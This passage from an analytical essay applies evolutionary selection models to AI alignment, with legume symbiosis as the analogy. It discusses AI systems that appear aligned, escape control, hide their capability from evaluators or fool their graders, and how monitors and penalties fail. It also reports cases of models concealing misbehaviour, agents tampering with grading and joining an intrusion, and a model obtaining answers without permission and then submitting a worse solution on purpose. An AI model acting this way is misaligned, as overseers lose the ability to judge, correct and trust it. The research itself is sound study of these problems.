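Even when selection favours some alignment, people may need more. In Lo and Zhao's model, aligned activity helps the human population grow and self-directed activity harms it, and both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant. In one set of simulations, the human population needed an aligned share of 0.32 to keep growing however abundant AI became. The share started lower, but human growth could raise it by increasing people's capacity to restore AI. Humans reached the required level within ten generations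 in 52% of 1,000 runs that differed only in when failures happened. Lo and Zhao show two of the runs in detail. Humans prospered in the run with five failures in the first generation and declined in the run with only one, because fewer failures let AI grow too fast.

In the model, AI could not drive the human population to zero if it depended entirely on humans to restore it after failures. As the human population shrank, each failure did more damage to the AI population, which gave people a chance to recover. Lo and Zhao stress that the real values of the model's parameters are hard to estimate, so their thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

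### Judging a team's work

AI systems are harder to judge when they work in teams, because a good result does not show which member contributed, just as the output of a mixed nodule does not show which strain fixed the nitrogen. Extending Lo and Zhao's example shows how much this could matter. Suppose each team member comes from a different lineage, and humans, who can judge only the team as a whole, restore each member with a probability equal to the share of the team that was aligned. In a team of five, an instance that switches to aligned behaviour raises its own chance of restoration by only 20 percentage points, and raises the other four members' chances by the same amount.

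With the earlier numbers, the aligned share settles at 0.20 if humans can judge instances separately, 0.10 if they judge pairs and 0.04 if they judge teams of five. Rewards in normal cycles also have less effect when humans judge larger groups. A reward given with perfect judgement would have to be 10% of normal yield to favour full alignment when instances are judged separately, but 50% when they are judged in teams of five.

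The loss disappears if all the members of a team belong to one lineage, because the reward then goes to the right lineage whichever member earned it. A nodule with a single strain works the same way. People could also separate the agents' contributions using records of what each one did, provided the agents could not alter those records or make them misleading.

### Who pays for careful judging

Judging AI systems carefully takes time and money, but people who don't do it can benefit too. Lo and Zhao model this with two kinds of people, those who judge carefully and those who support AI systems indiscriminately. If both benefit equally from aligned AI, the careful ones are worse off because only they spend time and money on judging, and selection removes them. AI systems then lose their incentive to be aligned.

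A few careful people may also achieve nothing. In the example without rewards, if careful people always judge correctly and everyone else judges at random, more than 71% of people have to be careful before selection favours any alignment. If careful people are right only 90% of the time, the figure rises to 89%. Rare punishers faced the same difficulty in Weyl and colleagues' model of hosts and symbionts.

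Careful judging can sustain itself if those who do it keep enough of the benefit. For example, a company that tests AI systems before buying one may avoid a bad supplier that its less careful competitors choose. In the model, careful judging then spreads once a critical share of people practise it, but below that share it still disappears.

In the model, careful judging is an inherited trait, so it changes over human generations. Real customers would have the same incentive to leave the work to others, but they could stop paying for tests within months. Governments can avoid this problem by requiring tests or paying for them, as they do with other public goods. Amodei's proposal would make testing mandatory, though the tests would still have to be accurate.

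### Penalties that reward appearances

Humans can also limit the spread of an AI system they judge to be self-directed, for example by restricting its use or withholding computing power. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI under such a penalty. One is self-directed and another is aligned. A third is self-directed but uses some of its resources to appear aligned, and a fourth uses some of its resources to spread outside human control.

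In their example, alignment uses up 10% of resources, appearing aligned uses 15% and escaping control uses 20%. Humans misjudge 10% of both self-directed and aligned instances, but never catch the third type. The table gives the growth of each type relative to a self-directed type that faces no penalty:

| Penalty (share of growth removed) | Self-directed | Aligned | Appears aligned | Escapes control |
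|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Aligned systems do best if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. With a lighter penalty, self-directed behaviour is still more advantageous than aligned behaviour. A heavier penalty does too much damage to the aligned systems that humans misjudge, so systems that only appear aligned overtake them.

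The size of the penalty matters less than how hard it is to fool the humans who judge AI systems. Better judging widens the range of penalties that work. If humans misjudge only 5% of instances, even the maximum penalty favours aligned systems. If they misjudge 20%, the penalty has to be between about 16% and 28%, and above an error rate of about 27% no penalty works. But if appearing aligned uses no more resources than being aligned, no penalty favours the aligned type, however accurately humans judge ordinary cases.

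Lo and Zhao cite two cases in which AI systems responded to evaluation in this way. In a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, much of the activity of about 1,200 AI agents was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with their grading system. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

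Even a well-chosen penalty has a lasting effect only if something else favours alignment after the penalty ends. Suppose alignment uses up 5% of resources, humans support all systems equally and there are 50 AI cycles in a human generation. The ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems then falls to about 8% of its starting value within that generation. The decline is slower where human support still favours some alignment. In three simulated cases, the average aligned share was at least 0.87 over the first human generation after controls ended, but it was falling towards values between 0.20 and 0.48. A population of AI systems could therefore look well aligned for decades while selection was making it less aligned.

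### When misaligned variants spread

Mohseni reaches a related condition by a different route. In his model, AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a share to humans, and misaligned ones leave nothing. Misaligned variants spread if

chance of detection × fraction of resources removed < share that aligned variants leave to humans.

Suppose aligned variants leave 25% of their resources to humans, and monitors remove half the resources of any misaligned variant they detect. If monitors detect 80% of misaligned variants, the expected sanction is 40%, which is more than the 25% that aligned variants give up, so the misaligned variants die out. If monitors detect only 40%, the expected sanction is 20%, and the misaligned variants spread.

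Sanctions become less stable if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because each misaligned variant that replaces an aligned one also removes a reliable monitor. In this example, if the detection rate starts at 80%, misaligned variants die out when they make up less than 37.5% of the population and take over when they make up more. Fig wasps without pollen, by contrast, face a higher expected penalty as they become more common. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they monitor.

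One well-aligned AI would not make up for badly aligned ones. When several AI systems care about people, each benefits from what the others give and so has less reason to give anything itself. If the systems grow in proportion to what they keep, a single insufficiently aligned system with resources can keep people where they were before AI, or leave them worse off.

Mohseni also shows why tests may fail to reveal how capable an AI is. Suppose people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and being allowed to continue is worth 100 units to the AI. If evaluators detect 30% of attempts to hide capability, hiding is worthwhile if it uses up less than 70 units. In the model, as long as highly capable AIs are not too common, all of them then hide their capability, including the aligned ones. Evaluators therefore can't infer from a poor test result that an AI is weak, and finding that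 an AI hid its capability gives them no evidence that it is misaligned.

This is a problem for any rule that depends only on capability. Amodei's waiting period, for example, would apply to models with much greater capabilities. A model that strongly valued shaping its successors would have a reason to appear less capable than it was.

### Do models behave well for the right reasons?

A model that aims to please whoever scores it behaves just like one that aims to do what its developers want, as long as the scores reward what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their answers during training. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and company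 memos, with thousands of documents used in the training. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks in which a model could break an explicit promise in order to finish. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from two stages of a training run:

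| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's behaviour depended much more on what it had learned about the grader's preferences. The copies learned opposite things about the grader and the leadership, so a model that followed the leadership's preferences should have moved the other way. The method also identified the right party when Højmark and colleagues tested it on models they had trained to please a grader, users or company leaders.

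These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so released models may break promises at different rates. Still, the percentages show that training for capability can make a model more responsive to its grader. Learning to cheat on tests had a similar effect on a smaller OpenAI model, whose average shift towards the grader's preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

A high score on an alignment test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave when nobody is grading it. Some models also recognise that they are being tested. When researchers stated the grader's preference openly, models sometimes treated it as a trap and gave the answer they thought the evaluators wanted. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case reported by Anthropic, in which a version of its Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution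 because a perfect score might look suspicious.

Monitoring models in use could catch what tests miss. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Where the comparison with a legume breaks down

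A legume has to work with the bacteria that mutation and migration supply. It can give a strain more or less carbon, but it cannot change the strain's genes to make it fix more nitrogen. AI developers choose which variants to create, and they can retrain a model that behaves badly instead of waiting for a better one to outcompete it. Alignment could therefore become common even where the selection in Lo and Zhao's model would not favour it. But developers' choices also reflect what sells, and Lo and Zhao note that their model leaves out selection by the organisations that build and deploy AI.

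Retraining also requires the developer to judge the model's behaviour. A model trained on scores from a flawed grader may learn to satisfy the grader, as the later version of o3 seems to have done. A plant avoids part of this problem because it responds to the nitrogen it receives, or to something closely tied to it. A rhizobium also cannot recognise a trial period and fix nitrogen only until it ends, whereas a capable model may anticipate a test and behave differently afterwards.

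People could copy legumes by rewarding AI systems for their results in actual use. That works best when the results are easy to see and mistakes are easy to reverse. A legume that hosts a poor strain wastes some carbon before it cuts the nodule off, whereas a highly capable AI could do lasting harm before anyone had judged it.
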